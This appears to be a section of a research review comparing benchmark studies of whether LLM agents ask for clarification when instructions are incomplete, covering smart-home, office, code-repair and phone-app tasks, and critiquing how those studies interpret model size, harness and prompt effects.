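The two GPT models did best with complete instructions and worst with incomplete ones. A planner that does well with complete instructions may therefore be a poor choice for a user who leaves out details.

Pro and Sol are presumably the larger models in their families. Sol did 3.4 points better than Luna on incomplete instructions, but Pro did 5.3 points worse than Flash. Much of Pro's deficit is due to its slowness. Pro hit the five-minute limit before finishing in 17.5% of these runs, compared with 0.3% for Flash. Without those runs, Pro's success rate is 23.6% and Flash's is 24.9%, although the slow runs may also have been the hard ones.

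The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. With incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Average request rates had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. That comparison depends on NullClaw, since the other three harnesses had similar rates.

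Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run they calculated

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

*C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. A run without a question counts as *J*, and a run with one counts as *F*. When the goal was missing, estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them. These estimates are generous because they assume that one question recovers every missing detail.

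An agent can leave a task unfinished without asking for clarification. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but without a broken rule. In 57 of those 112, the agent had not asked for clarification.

The 0% for missing rules also needs careful interpretation. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, but the scoring still applied rules they hadn't been given. In the published example, a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version bans access to protected files. The version without rules omits the ban and instructs the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this instruction failed. Similarly, a household robot would fail for using the good china after being told to take any cup that looked right.

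### Asking when there is someone to answer

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and selected 285 incomplete versions. They gave agents an `ask_user` tool and a simulated user who replied. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent used the tool.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
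| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Larger models did not consistently ask for clarification more often than smaller ones in either the Claude or Gemini family. Opus, the larger Claude model, asked as often as Sonnet on tool-use tasks but much less often on office work. Gemini Pro asked more often than the smaller Flash on two benchmarks and less often on the third. Sonnet's rate of asking ranged from 79% to 11% across tasks, so the type of task mattered more than the differences between models within either family.

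Rarely asking for clarification wasn't always a mistake. In 35 of the 100 code-repair versions, agents could reliably work out the missing information themselves. Without a tool for asking questions, Sonnet solved 79% of the code tasks at least once in three tries, and it did no better with the tool. GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% once it could ask.

A language model also judged the questions, but only in trials that contained at least one. It found too many questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials. It found too few in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's trials and 27% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 25% for both Claude models and 21% for GPT-5.2. The 31% applies only to Flash, although Pu and colleagues report it for the whole Gemini family. It also doesn't measure how often Flash guessed silently, because it leaves out trials with no questions, which were half of Flash's tool-use trials and all of its code-repair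 trials.

Changing the prompt could affect the number of questions more than switching models within a family did. Given the same tasks in 300 tool-use trials, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting with the model and waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

Pu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on the office tasks under four prompting strategies. They report that it asked most often, in 80% of trials, when it had to write an explicit plan, and suggest that planning reveals uncertainty. But GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of office trials in their main comparison, apparently with the simplest strategy, so it isn't clear that planning made it ask more.

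### Two phone agents that couldn't ask

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate phone apps, such as the one for ordering from McDonald's. The most detailed instructions describe each step on the screen, while the vaguest are requests like "Order a hamburger meal." Two agents, AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, had no way to ask questions and completed none of the vaguest tasks. AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions.

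The test was built to make guessing fail. Wherever an app has a default setting that the instruction doesn't mention, the hidden answer differs from that default. For example, if the app suggests Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. Real users often want the default, so an agent that guessed would do better with them than it did here.

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents without interaction fail "regardless of the underlying model's reasoning strength", but their experiment doesn't isolate reasoning strength. AutoGLM is a 9-billion-parameter model in its own framework, while MobileAgentV2 uses GPT-4o in a different one, and they didn't run either agent both with and without reasoning. The conclusion is still right for a choice only the user can make, but the experiment doesn't show whether a better reasoner would ask more often if it could.

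They also describe AutoGLM and Qwen-3-VL-8B as having "zero willingness to interact". That is unfair to AutoGLM, which had no way to ask questions. Qwen could ask but rarely did, and its questions recovered an average of 2.4% of the missing information. UI-Tars-7B, in the same framework and with the same action for asking, recovered 12.0%. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difference is more likely due to their training.

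The only ablation concerns a third agent, Fairy, which can ask the user questions. When asking was switched off, its success rate on a selection of incomplete tasks fell from 100% to 0%. The selection contained only tasks that Fairy had already solved, so the rate could not have risen, but the drop does show that those successes depended on the user's answers.

### Why the rankings don't isolate size

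A trend by size or release date across these models would be hard to interpret, because each model's results also depend on the prompt, harness, tasks and scoring. *SMH-Bench* instructs models to ask when something is missing, while *LHAW* paired its original prompt with a tool for asking and tested a different kind of work. Any of these factors could explain a higher rate in one study than in the other.

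Comparing models within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ in generation as well as size. Even two models released together may have had different training data or different amounts of reasoning training, and companies often don't publish parameter counts.

Some habits may depend more on how a developer trains its models than on model size. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than the Claude and Gemini models on all three benchmarks in LHAW, and GPT-5.4 asked more needless questions than the Claude or Gemini model in the smart-home study. This evidence comes from only two studies, and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked even more needless questions than GPT-5.4.

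### From lamps and files to cups

A smart-home controller has much the same job as a robot planner, so a model that acts on "The room is too dark" without asking which lamp would probably also act on "put the cup away" without asking for clarification. The harness should also affect robot planners, because they run inside such software too.

The rates probably won't carry over from software agents to robots. A software agent can often find a missing detail by opening another file, whereas a robot may have to drive to another room and could still misidentify what it sees there.

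A robot's mistakes are also more serious. A lamp's brightness can be reset in a second, and the agents in *AM-BENCH* worked in isolated containers where a wrong result harmed nobody. But if a robot fills the wrong jar with honey, someone has to wash it, and if it breaks a cup, the damage is permanent. A good planner should therefore ask about smaller doubts before an action that is hard to undo. Sonnet 4.5 asked less under the busy-executive prompt, which made interruptions seem disruptive, but none of these four studies tests whether a model asks more when a mistake can't be reversed.

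Allowing repeated attempts also makes software agents look more capable. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. By that standard, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 39.9% of the incomplete tasks in *AM-BENCH*, but single attempts succeeded only 24.8% of the time. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a robot handling someone's belongings.
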